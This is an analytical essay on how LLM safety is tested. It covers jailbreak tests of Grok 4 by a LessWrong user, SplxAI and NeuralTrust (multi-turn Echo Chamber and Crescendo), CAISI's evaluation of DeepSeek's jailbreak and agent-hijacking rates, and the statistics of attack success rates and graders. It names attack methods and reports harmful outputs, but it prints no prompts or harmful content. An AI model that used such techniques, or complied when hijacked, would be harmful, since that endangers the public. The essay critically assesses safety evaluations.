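Barak's remark that even R1 sometimes needed a jailbreak implied that Grok 4 often didn't. Three tests from the first week after Grok 4's release on 9 July 2025 are relevant to this claim. The anonymous LessWrong tester asked the model for dangerous information almost directly. The security firm SplxAI ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios with its own software, and another security firm, NeuralTrust, tried by hand to get the model to comply over a conversation.

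### Nearly plain requests

The LessWrong tester used Grok 4 on 10 and 11 July without role-play, social engineering or gradual escalation. The model still gave detailed instructions for making two nerve agents and the opioid fentanyl. It also helped with growing plague bacteria and building a nuclear weapon, wrote propaganda calling for terrorist attacks, and described a method of suicide. The tester thought the nuclear answer mattered least, because hardly anyone can get the material.

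Some of these requests were indirect, some came with a flimsy excuse, and the tester later mentioned working on the wording of one so that a single short message would be enough. The requests still took far less effort than the automated search Cisco ran against R1.

The post shows that Grok 4 would answer such requests, but not how often. The tester didn't say how many requests the model refused, gave no results for other models on the same requests, and didn't report checking whether the instructions were correct. With nerve agents, even an occasional answer is a serious failure. The tester also noted that the previous model, Grok 3, had given some of the same kinds of answer, so xAI had reason to look for the problem before it released Grok 4. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that a later model, Grok 4.5, complied with none of 36 harmful chemistry requests, each sent ten times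 without a jailbreak. However, FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 was still far cheaper to jailbreak than Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

SplxAI's *Grok 4 Without Guardrails* (2025), published on 14 July, compared Grok 4 with OpenAI's GPT-4o, with no system prompt for either model. Grok 4 scored 0.30 out of 100 on security and 0.42 on safety, while GPT-4o scored 33.78 and 18.04. *GPT-5 Under Fire* (2025), a later report by the same firm under the name SPLX, explains the two categories. Security covers jailbreaks, access to sensitive data and prompt injection, which is an attempt to override a model's instructions. Safety covers harmful content and misuse. SplxAI says that over 99% of the prompt injections succeeded against Grok 4, so the scores appear to be the percentage of attacks that failed.

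These scores come from attacks, so they don't show how Grok 4 responds to a plain request. But at least some of the attacks were crude. One that had been public for more than a year got Grok 4 to give instructions for an explosive on only the third test run.

### What the system prompt changed

The title of SplxAI's report calls Grok 4 a "total safety failure", but the rest of the results make that much less alarming for most companies that might build on the model. When SplxAI repeated the attacks with a basic system prompt it had written for a finance chatbot, Grok 4's scores rose to 90.74 on security and 98.81 on safety. SplxAI then strengthened the prompt with its Prompt Hardening tool, which raised the scores to 93.60 and 100.

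The "total failure" therefore occurred when the model ran without a system prompt. SplxAI itself associates that condition with hobbyists' scripts and misconfigured accounts. A company building a customer chatbot would normally write a system prompt. CyberScoop's *Why skipping security prompting on Grok’s newest model is a huge mistake* included this condition in its headline but said that Grok 4 needed "substantial" security prompting, even though SplxAI's basic prompt had already produced nearly all of the improvement.

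The near-zero scores without a system prompt still matter, because someone who wants to misuse Grok 4 can pay for direct access and not write one. Only the model's own training and any safeguards xAI adds can then stop that person, so these scores are the better guide to deliberate misuse. A bank's customer can't remove the bank's instructions from its chatbot, so the scores with a system prompt are the better guide for a company worried about its own product.

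SplxAI's July report gives no scores for GPT-4o with a system prompt, so it doesn't show whether one would have improved GPT-4o's scores as much as Grok 4's. The firm's other reports from that summer supply some of the missing data. SplxAI's *We Broke Kimi K2, the New Open Model, in Minutes* (2025) covers Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. SPLX's *GLM-4.5. Can It Pass the Enterprise AI Security Test* (2025) covers GLM-4.5, from another Chinese company, Z.ai, and *GPT-5 Under Fire* has a fuller set of scores for GPT-4o. Each cell in the table gives the security score first and the safety score second.

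| Model | No system prompt | Basic prompt | Hardened prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 0.30 / 0.42 | 90.74 / 98.81 | 93.60 / 100 |
| GPT-4o (July report) | 33.78 / 18.04 | not given | not given |
| GPT-4o (August report) | 81.95 / 20.06 | 52.37 / 94.54 | 94.40 / 97.62 |
| GPT-5 | 2.26 / 13.57 | 43.27 / 57.15 | 55.40 / 51.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.63 / 39.72 | 67.98 / 99.20 | 83.69 / 98.77 |
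| Kimi K2 | 1.55 / 4.47 | 44.56 / 65.08 | 59.52 / 82.70 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1.64 / 5.37 | 54.11 / 98.94 | 95.48 / 99.86 |

Grok 4 had the lowest scores of all the models when tested without a prompt. With a basic prompt, it had the highest security score and a safety score within half a point of the best. Three other models, including GPT-5, also scored below 3 on security without a prompt, so the weakness was common, though more severe in Grok 4.

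The most likely explanation is that xAI had trained Grok 4 to follow instructions closely but had done little to make it refuse harmful requests without being told to. This fits xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), which reports that the model refuses far more harmful requests when the system prompt contains a refusal policy.

The exact scores are less reliable than the overall pattern. GPT-4o's security score without a prompt rose from 33.78 in July to 81.95 in August, and SPLX didn't explain why. In the August results, the score fell to 52.37 when SPLX added a basic prompt. Either the test or the model changed between the two reports, or one of the figures is wrong.

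Testing without a prompt also makes some failures unavoidable. SplxAI's third score, business alignment, covers things like refusing requests outside the company's business. Without a prompt, Grok 4, GPT-4o, Claude and Kimi K2 all scored 0 on it, since nobody had told them what the business was. Part of the security score may have the same problem, because a model without instructions can't tell which data to protect. The missing prompt doesn't excuse failures on the safety score, because a model should refuse to explain how to make a bomb even without a finance company's instructions.

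The finance prompt may also have distorted the results in the other direction, by making Grok 4 look safer. A chatbot told to discuss only finance can refuse a question about explosives simply because it is off topic. A general assistant has to answer chemistry questions and still refuse the dangerous ones, so Grok 4's score of 98.81 might not apply to one.

SplxAI sells the hardening tool and credits it with making Grok 4 "ready for enterprise use". By the firm's own numbers, the basic prompt added about 90 points to the security score and 98 to the safety score, and the tool then added three points to security and one to safety. The tool raised the business alignment score more, from 86.18 to 98.20. It rewrites the prompt until the model resists the attacks that had succeeded. If SplxAI then scored the new prompt on those same attacks, the hardened scores are too high. SplxAI doesn't report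 holding back any attacks for a final test.

The LessWrong tester apparently used xAI's own chat service, since the post mentions a $30 price and says that Grok 4 searched X, Musk's social network, while answering. xAI writes the system prompt for that service, so if this is right, Grok 4 gave out nerve agent instructions even with a system prompt in place. SplxAI thought that "a few dozen lines" of carefully tested text could make the difference between chaos and control. xAI could have tried that before the launch, at almost no cost, in addition to the filters it added a few days afterward.

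### Persuasion over several messages

On 11 July, NeuralTrust tested Grok 4 by combining two jailbreaks that use persuasion over several messages, its own Echo Chamber and Microsoft's Crescendo. SecurityWeek's *Grok-4 Falls to a Jailbreak Two Days After Its Release* gives the success rates as 67% for instructions to make a Molotov cocktail, 50% for methamphetamine and 30% for a toxin. The researchers chose these goals by hand from the paper that introduced Crescendo, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Grok-4 Jailbroken Two Days After Release Using Combined Attack*.

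Neither article gives the number of attempts NeuralTrust made, and nor does TechTalks' *Jailbreaking Grok-4* (2025), although its writer had written comments from the firm's research director, Ahmad Alobaid. The percentages roughly indicate the minimum. A rate of 67% could be two successes in three attempts, and 50% could be one in two. A rate of 30% needs at least ten attempts, assuming NeuralTrust rounded to the nearest whole percent. Three successes in ten would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. If NeuralTrust made that few attempts, Grok 4 may have been no better at withholding instructions for the toxin than for the Molotov cocktail.

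NeuralTrust has since rewritten its account, Pignati's *Grok-4 Jailbreak* (2025). The version updated in October 2026 still doesn't give the number of attempts, but it says that Grok 4 had no system prompt during the test, which none of the three July articles mentions. If so, NeuralTrust tested much the same bare model as SplxAI, and a good system prompt might have lowered NeuralTrust's success rates too. But the claim comes from a page that the firm revised more than a year later and that advertises its software for catching this type of attack.

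The July articles report no results for other models under the combined attack, so the three percentages can't show that Grok 4 was unusually vulnerable to it. Other work by NeuralTrust suggests that it wasn't. *Security of AI*, a mailing-list post, quotes the firm's claim that Echo Chamber alone, tested on several GPT and Gemini models, succeeded over 90% of the time in half of the categories of harm and over 40% of the time in the rest. The comparison is rough because those categories differ from the three goals in the Grok 4 test.

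In *The Echo Chamber Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreak*, Alobaid, Jordà Roca and colleagues (2026) tried the Echo Chamber attack by hand on Grok 4 and four rival models, with three harmful tasks and at most four attempts at each. The attack succeeded on all three tasks against Grok 4, but also against an updated R1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Chinese model Qwen3. It succeeded on two against GPT-4.1 and was stopped by moderation on the third, which is a very small lead for GPT-4.1 in a test of three tasks.

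They also ran an automated version of the attack on twelve other tasks, but did not include Grok 4 in that test. The attack succeeded 50% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 73% against Gemini 2.5 Flash. These rates are close to the range that NeuralTrust had reported for Grok 4. Every model in the test refused all twelve requests when the researchers made them directly. The LessWrong post suggests that Grok 4 might not have refused them.

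OpenAI's next major release, GPT-5, did no better than Grok 4 against SPLX and NeuralTrust. Both firms jailbroke it within a day, according to Security Boulevard's *It Took a Day for SPLX, NeuralTrust to Jailbreak OpenAI’s GPT-5* (2025). A quick jailbreak by a security firm was therefore a poor way to tell a careless developer from a careful one in the summer of 2025.

NeuralTrust's results are hard to reconcile with the LessWrong post. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the firm's first attempt was too direct and set off Grok 4's safeguards, so the model did have some. NeuralTrust's elaborate method got instructions for a toxin only 30% of the time, while the LessWrong tester, in the same few days, got instructions for two nerve agents by asking almost outright. This may be partly because NeuralTrust counted its failures, while the LessWrong tester published only successes. Their prompts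 were also worded differently, and they may have used different versions of the product.

It is also unclear how much of NeuralTrust's success came from persuasion. In one case Grok 4 produced the harmful answer in a single turn, before the researchers had used Crescendo. The July articles don't report how often the model would have answered the same requests without an attack. If it sometimes would have, part of the 67% is due to weak default behaviour. To find out, the testers could have sent Grok 4 and its rivals the same plain requests many times, with and without xAI's system prompt, but none of the three reported doing so.

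## The US government's evaluation of DeepSeek, and whether it was fair

Unlike the early tests of Grok 4, CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek, published on 30 September 2025, compared models side by side. It tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones, and the DeepSeek models did worse on almost everything. CAISI has no security product to sell, but it is part of a government that wants American AI to win, and critics such as Hartford think this influenced the result.

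### What CAISI tested

The DeepSeek models were R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1, the company's best model in the test. The American models were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and open-weight gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. According to NIST's announcement of the results, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI used 19 benchmarks (standard sets of tasks or questions), 13 of which measured performance. Some of the 19 were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and other federal agencies.

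According to *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025), CAISI ran the models from their weights (their parameters) instead of through the developers' services. That can only be true of the open-weight models, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't let anyone download GPT-5 or Opus 4.

The announcement gives several results only as ratios, but Ticong and Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* give some of the underlying rates.

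| Test | DeepSeek | US models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered malicious requests under a common jailbreak | 94% (R1-0528) | 8% | NIST |
| Hijacked agent tried to steal two-factor login codes | 37% (R1) | 4% | Ticong |
| Hijacked agent wrote phishing emails | 48% (V3.1) | 0% (leading US model) | Daily Security Review |
| Repeated misleading party narratives in English | 5% (V3.1) | 2–3% | Ticong |
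| Repeated misleading party narratives in Chinese | 12% (V3.1) | 2–3% | Ticong |
| Solved hacking tasks (Cybench) | 40% (V3.1) | 74% (GPT-5) | Ticong |
| Fixed real software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 55% | 63–67% | Ticong |

### Jailbreaks and hijacked agents

The 94% figure is unsurprising given the earlier tests, in which most jailbreaks worked on R1. The 8% figure is more surprising, because jailbreaks worked on OpenAI's reasoning models more often than that in those tests. American developers may have greatly improved their safeguards by the autumn. They may also have trained their models against the jailbreak CAISI used, which was well known.

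If so, the American companies had fixed a known weakness and DeepSeek hadn't, which is a fair criticism of DeepSeek. But someone trying other jailbreaks wouldn't necessarily fail 92% of the time against GPT-5. CAISI's later method deals with this better. For NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI tried 30 public jailbreaks on hacking requests and used the most effective one for each model. It also measured how much relevant detail the answers contained, because a model can respond to a jailbreak without giving useful information.

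CAISI's best-known hijacking figure is that agents running on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those on American frontier models to follow an attacker's instructions. NIST doesn't give the two averages behind this ratio. If the ratio compares two averages, the American one was at most about 8%, since DeepSeek's can't be above 100%. But the rates could be 12% and 1% or 96% and 8%, which would be very different risks for a company choosing a model.

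The rates for single attacks in the table suggest that DeepSeek's agents failed often enough to matter. An agent that sends phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts isn't fit to handle email from strangers without further protection. However, the rates are for different DeepSeek models, and neither is the average used to calculate the ratio. The tests also took place in a simulated environment.

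### Political answers

Daily Security Review reports that CAISI tested the models for censorship and propaganda by asking them 190 open questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations. It then checked the answers for inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. According to the announcement, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many of these narratives as the American models did.

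By Ticong's rates, V3.1 repeated such narratives about twice as often as the American models in English and at least four times as often in Chinese, though even the Chinese rate was only 12%. R1-0528 may have been worse. CAISI later tested another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, with an expanded set of questions. NIST reported that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, and that R1-0528 was just as censored. CAISI warns against comparing those scores directly with the ones from September.

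Hartford complains that nobody tested the American models for American bias. He's right that the test covered only one government's narratives, so it can't show that American models are politically neutral. It can still show that DeepSeek's models repeat false statements that suit the Chinese government, which matters to anyone who wants to use those models for, say, a history course.

Chinese rules push developers in the opposite direction, as the safety test by Ying and colleagues showed. DeepSeek could therefore fail the US government's test by giving an answer that Chinese rules require.

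### Capability and use

The best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest on software engineering and hacking tasks, where NIST says the best American model solved "over 20% more". MeriTalk reported this as DeepSeek's best model being 20% behind in its ability to solve tasks, but the table shows very different gaps for the two kinds of task. On fixing software bugs, the best American score of 67% is about a fifth higher than DeepSeek's 55%. On Cybench, a hacking benchmark, GPT-5 solved 85% more tasks than V3.1, a gap of 34 percentage points.

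DeepSeek's models came close to the American ones in mathematics and science, according to *New Major Study Suggests DeepSeek Still Lags Behind Top American Models* (2025) by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington national security research institute. FDD also noted that DeepSeek's newer models far outperformed its older ones despite American limits on chip exports, and argued for broader limits. Lutnick had drawn a more reassuring conclusion from the same evaluation, that DeepSeek was "trailing far behind".

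CAISI also measured how widely people were using DeepSeek. Downloads from model-sharing platforms had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025, but DeepSeek was much less well known then, so a large percentage increase was likely. Usage figures are more informative. Ticong reports that V3.1 handled 97.5 million queries in its first four weeks on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. That was about 25% more than the American open-weight model CAISI used for comparison handled in its first month.

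### Which American models?

Hartford's most serious complaint is about which models CAISI chose for comparison. He says that it left out other open models, such as Llama and those from the French company Mistral, and that including them would have shown the weakness to be common to open models. He is wrong that CAISI tested no other open models, since it tested gpt-oss, which is open-weight. Elsewhere in his essay he calls gpt-oss "hilariously easy to jailbreak", but he gives no test results.

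CAISI's results for gpt-oss are the best evidence against him on jailbreaks. According to the full report, DeepSeek's models helped with a majority of the malicious requests under a well-known jailbreak, while neither the American frontier models nor gpt-oss did. Since gpt-oss is also an open-weight model, DeepSeek's failure to resist that jailbreak was not simply a result of publishing its weights.

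The same report supports him more on hijacking than the announcement does. The 12-fold gap is between R1-0528 and two closed models, GPT-5 and Opus 4. CAISI says only that gpt-oss "matched or exceeded" the robustness of all the DeepSeek models, so gpt-oss may have been no better than DeepSeek's best. The 12-fold figure is therefore of little use to anyone choosing between open-weight models.

Llama's absence matters too, because most jailbreaks had worked on it in the earlier tests and CAISI's might have as well. CAISI also left out Grok 4, which had been on sale for twelve weeks and had scored close to zero in SplxAI's tests without a system prompt. The announcement's headline finding compares DeepSeek with "U.S. models", but these were four models from two companies. With Llama and Grok 4 included, the American average would probably have been well above 8%. CAISI's evidence supports the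 claim that DeepSeek's models had weaker safeguards than OpenAI's and Anthropic's, but not that Chinese models in general have weaker safeguards than American ones.

Hartford would also have liked a comparison with early American models such as GPT-3, from 2020. Such a comparison might show that DeepSeek was at a stage its rivals had already passed, but it would not make V3.1 any safer for someone choosing a model in 2025.

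### The service that CAISI did not test

CAISI did not test DeepSeek's own service, which has a filter. The 2025 announcement doesn't discuss this choice, but CAISI explained its practice in the GLM-5.2 assessment. It tests Chinese open-weight models without adding system-level safeguards, because that is how they would run for someone who hosts them without any, while it tests closed American models with the safeguards that ordinary customers get. CAISI also warns that testing DeepSeek's own service could give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

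The difference could be large, since DeepSeek reported that its filter stopped nearly all of R1's unsafe answers to jailbroken questions. If CAISI used the same arrangement in 2025, the 94% measures DeepSeek's model alone, while the scores for GPT-5 and Opus 4 may include the effect of filters. The missing filter probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because gpt-oss also resisted the jailbreak, and it would have had no company filter either if CAISI ran it from downloaded weights.

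CAISI's choice was reasonable for people who download a model and for companies that build products on it, but the results are much less informative for users of DeepSeek's app. CAISI didn't make this distinction in its announcement and warned of risks to "application developers, consumers and U.S. national security" together.

CAISI's choice helps Hartford's case on spying. Its security findings concern how the weights behave, not where a user's data goes, and the announcement doesn't report any backdoor or spyware in the weights. But a model on a private computer can still follow an attacker's instructions hidden in an email, even if DeepSeek receives nothing.

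### The price comparison

NIST states in a heading that DeepSeek models "cost more to use than comparable U.S. models". It bases this on one pair of models, V3.1 and GPT-5-mini, which performed similarly on the 13 performance benchmarks. GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average, which means that V3.1 cost about 54% more, not 35% more as MeriTalk reports.

CAISI compared the cost of completing tasks, but Hartford describes the finding as an unexplained claim about the price per token, the small unit of text by which AI companies charge. A model with a low price per token can still be expensive if it writes at length or needs many attempts, and according to Ticong, this extra work offset much of DeepSeek's price advantage. The full report also explains the choice of models and notes the comparison's limits, according to Daily Security Review.

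Comparing DeepSeek's best model with a small American one was sensible, since the two performed about equally well. But the result depended on a price that was about to change or already had. CryptoRank cites the testing firm Artificial Analysis as saying that DeepSeek had released newer models in the preceding weeks, with the same performance at less than half the price. If halving the price also halved the cost of the tasks, DeepSeek would have been about 23% cheaper than GPT-5-mini. CAISI's finding may have been correct for V3.1 but already out of date for DeepSeek's customers.

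### Private benchmarks

Hartford calls CAISI's use of private benchmarks "advocacy research", but keeping the questions private makes it less likely that a model has seen the answers in training or can look them up.

NIST reports that on Cybench, a public benchmark of 40 hacking tasks, CAISI identified three cases in which GPT-5 found a solution online instead of working it out. CAISI found no such cases for Opus 4, R1 or R1-0528. If these were three separate tasks and GPT-5 had one try at each, they would account for 7.5 percentage points of its score. That is too little to explain the 34-point gap with V3.1, but the online solutions did help the American side, and CAISI published the finding.

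Secrecy is harder to defend for the political questions than for the jailbreaks, because readers can't judge whether an answer is misleading without seeing the question and the grading standard. Readers can at least compare CAISI's jailbreak results with outside tests of R1, which also found high jailbreak success rates.

### V4 Pro, May 2026

CAISI addressed some of these complaints in its next evaluation of a DeepSeek flagship. It tested V4 Pro in April 2026 and published the results on 1 May as NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*. CAISI put the model about eight months behind the American frontier, level with GPT-5. DeepSeek's own benchmark results made it look about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

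To calculate the lag, CAISI borrowed a method from school testing called item response theory. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When ability and difficulty are equal, the model has a 50% chance. CAISI looked for the abilities and difficulties that best fitted the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to five fields. On the scale it used, an extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. For a given task, GPT-5.5's odds of success were therefore roughly twelve times as high.

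The scores on the nine benchmarks used for V4 Pro show where the lag came from.

| Benchmark | V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32% (estimated) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (software) | 44% | 41% | 60% | 78% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 74% | 73% | 79% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 46% | not given | 63% | 79% |
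| FrontierScience | 74% | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 90% | 87% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 90% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 93% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 96% | 92% | 94% | 99% |

V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and one of the science tests. It trailed by one to five points on two other benchmarks, and by 14 to 17 points on the hacking test, PortBench and the abstract puzzles. Whether V4 Pro was two or eight months behind depends largely on how much those three tests should count.

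CAISI built PortBench and keeps it private, so someone who shares Hartford's suspicions might distrust that result. But V4 Pro did no better on the puzzle test, which is run by an outside body, the ARC Prize Foundation. CAISI also says that it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, while DeepSeek chose which results to report. To check its setup, CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond. The measured lag is therefore fairly convincing for these tasks, though a user who mainly wants help with mathematics would see hardly any lag.

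CAISI's cost comparison now favoured DeepSeek. It excluded American models that performed significantly worse than V4 Pro or charged significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. It then compared what the two models cost to run on tasks that both had solved. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive across the seven. CAISI left out PortBench because the cost method couldn't handle that kind of scoring, and left out the puzzles because of technical problems with GPT-5.4 mini's run.

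That result is hard to reconcile with Hartford's view of CAISI as a tool for protecting American companies. If CAISI had only wanted to discourage the use of Chinese models, it could have left out the cost comparison or looked for an American model that won it. It did neither, and it explained how it chose the American model.

The V4 Pro evaluation has no results for jailbreaks, hijacking or political narratives, so it doesn't show whether DeepSeek had fixed the problems CAISI found in 2025. CAISI later included V4 in security tests as a comparison model for GLM-5.2.

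### The mandate and the White House

President Trump's July 2025 AI Action Plan told CAISI to study frontier models from China and publish evaluations of them. It also told CAISI to assess the capabilities of both American and "adversary" systems, but to look for security flaws and "malign foreign influence" in the adversaries' systems. The White House therefore chose the subject of the DeepSeek evaluation and many of its questions before CAISI ran any tests. CAISI is also the government's main point of contact for American AI companies, and NIST lists among its tasks guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by foreign governments.

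CAISI's one-sided mandate affects its choice of what to test more than the results it gets. It had to give the American models the same tests to compare them with DeepSeek, and the 94% result would be worrying even without a comparison. The bias shows more in what CAISI left out, such as Grok 4 and American political slant, and in headings that treat four American models as representative of the whole country.

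Lutnick said the report showed why relying on "foreign AI" was dangerous, although CAISI had tested models from only one foreign company. The evaluation did not show whether a French or Canadian model would be better or worse than DeepSeek's. The announcement that carried his statement also omitted CAISI's caveats, including that its results were preliminary.

Concern about political control has grown since officials asked CAISI's staff in 2026 to report informally to a White House office. That request came more than a year after the DeepSeek evaluation, so it can't have influenced that work, but it gives critics a better reason to doubt future evaluations. NIST released its GLM-5.2 assessment, which included some findings favourable to the Chinese model, on 17 July 2026, before the reported change. A published evaluation that embarrassed a large American developer would be a stronger test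 of the centre's independence.

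## Whether the scores measure what they are taken to measure

Even if a tester were fully independent, readers couldn't compare its attack success rates with those of other testers. In January 2025, Cisco reported a rate of 100% for DeepSeek's R1. In November, *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), also from Cisco, reported 18% for DeepSeek's V3.1. The January test used a program that searched for a jailbreak for each request, while the 18% rate came from sending each prompt once, so the difference doesn't show that DeepSeek had fixed most of the problem. When the November team let an attacker continue over several messages, V3.1's rate was 80%.

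### The size of the sample

Cisco tested R1 on only 50 requests, so luck in which requests were used could have affected the result. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that includes the true rate in at least 95% of such tests. If attacks succeed on a share p of all similar requests, the chance that all 50 succeed is p^50. This chance is 2.5% when p is 0.929. The exact method excludes lower values of p because they make the result too unlikely, so R1's interval runs from about 93% to 100%.

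| Model | Successful attacks | 95% exact interval |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 50 of 50 | 93% to 100% |
| Llama 3.1 | 48 of 50 | 86% to 99.5% |
| o1-preview | 13 of 50 | 15% to 40% |

The test results distinguish R1 from o1-preview, because their intervals are more than 50 points apart, but not from Llama. If the two failed attacks had been distributed at random among the 100 tests of R1 and Llama, both would have been on the same model about half the time.

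Cisco's later tests were much larger. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) sent 2,006 single prompts to each of 15 closed models. The margin of error was about two percentage points at most, calculated as 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate and n is the number of prompts. That formula works for thousands of prompts, but it gives a margin of zero for R1's 50 out of 50, so small tests need the exact method.

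Even with a large sample, an attack success rate can mislead if the requests aren't harmful. One study reported rates above 80% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on requests it counted as breaches of OpenAI's rules on political activity. Chouldechova and colleagues later reviewed ten requests in that category. They thought that answering one would clearly break the rules, that answering two clearly would not, and that the other seven were borderline.

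### Repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt at a request has the same chance p of succeeding, and the attempts are independent. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each try has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 30 independent tries succeeds is 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%. One tester could therefore correctly report 10% and another 96% for the same model. Without knowing how many tries Cisco's program had, nobody can convert its 100% for R1 into a single-try rate.

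Chouldechova and colleagues found this flaw in a published comparison of two ways of attacking a Llama 2 model, which reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The method that scored 89% generated 392 answers to each request and in effect needed only one of them to be harmful, while the other method generated a single answer. Even a 1% chance of success per try would reach 98% over 392 tries. In their own experiment, they sent 160 unaltered requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, with the randomness turned up, and got at least one success on 83% of them. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on that model. The two studies used different graders, and some of the 160 requests were the doubtful ones described above, but much of that jailbreak's apparent power may have come from asking repeatedly.

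The formula can't convert one study's rate into another's, because real requests differ in difficulty. In the hijacking experiment in CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the average success rate rose from 57% with one try to 80% with 25. It would have reached practically 100% if every task had had a 57% chance on every try, so some tasks must have been far harder than others. Ten requests with an average success rate of 10% on a single try could each have a 10% chance, in which case about 96% of them would succeed within 30 tries. But if one always works and the other nine never do, the rate stays at 10% however many tries the tester makes. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) accounts for this by estimating how the chances vary between requests before projecting the effect of more tries.

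Testers must also decide how to score a request that works on some tries and fails on others. They usually count it as broken if any try works. *The Great Pretender* (2026) considers a stricter rule, under which every try must work. Over 30 tries, a request with a 90% chance of working each time is almost certain to count as broken under the usual rule, but has only a 4% chance under the stricter one.

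Testers can reasonably allow many tries, since real attackers can try again. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to a small Llama 2 model. None succeeded on a single try, but half succeeded when each was given 100 tries, according to the stricter of two graders. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence that a model will keep refusing. Comparisons become misleading when one model or attack gets more tries than another. In a separate test on the model Vicuna, they first allowed one attack up to 25 answers per request and another only one, and the first attack led by 32 points. When both were allowed five, the first attack trailed by 50 points. The researchers had also cut the number of separate searches it could run, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

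### Who grades the answers

Most testers don't read every answer but use a grader, which may be a list of refusal phrases, a classifier trained for the task or another language model. Nguyen and colleagues compared all three on eight attacks against three models. One attack translated requests into languages that are rare in training data. The phrase list counted it as successful in 144 of 150 cases (96%), and the language model in 4 of 150 (2.7%). It ranked as the best of the eight attacks under the phrase list and the worst under the language model. The researchers looked at 50 of Vicuna's answers to this attack and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The phrase list counted those answers as successes because they contained no refusal.

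Language models also disagree with each other as graders. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) gave eight models the same 900 answers and the same written instructions, and asked which answers complied with a harmful request. The share they counted as compliant ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. Most of the spread came from three small models that classified harmful answers as merely evasive, especially answers written as fiction or history. One of the three found no harmful answers in a second set of 900, but it still agreed with a stronger grader on 78% of the set because most of the answers were obvious refusals. Without the three small models, the highest share was still 1.7 to 2.8 times the lowest, depending on the set. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports that, of about 12 million answers from a small Qwen model, one grader counted 4.4% as jailbroken and another 0.3%.

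Graders in jailbreak studies sometimes count too many successes, which is the error critics usually assume. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 answers from attacks on four open-weight models. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, automatic graders matched the human labels only slightly more often than chance, and even when several graders agreed with each other, they could be wrong. But the study included only answers that another grader had already flagged as harmful. This left out plain refusals, which are easy to grade, so the graders' accuracy over a whole test would be much better than a coin flip. It also means that the study can't show how many harmful answers graders miss.

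Automatic graders can miss many harmful answers. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), one person checked 618 answers, most of them chosen because the grader had found them difficult. That person judged about 85% of the answers the grader had flagged to be harmful, but the grader had flagged only 69% of the answers the person judged harmful. Bin Safi's human annotators also found more compliance than the main automatic grader did, 27% against 17% on one set and 28% against 15% on the other. Graders err in both directions, so nobody can correct a published rate without knowing how the grader performed on that study's answers.

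The more times a test repeats a request, the more likely a grader is to count at least one harmless answer as a jailbreak. On the 20 hardest requests in *Escaping Alignment*, one grader wrongly counted about 1.4% of answers as jailbreaks, and almost all the jailbreaks it counted were false. If such errors are independent, 50 harmless answers to one request have about an even chance of producing at least one false success. This may explain a result in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, where the attack that relied most on repeated sampling had the highest success rate of the attacks compared. Its rate became the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged answers that people judged harmful.

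That correction removes false successes but doesn't add the missed ones. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula that covers both, for the case of one answer per request:

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

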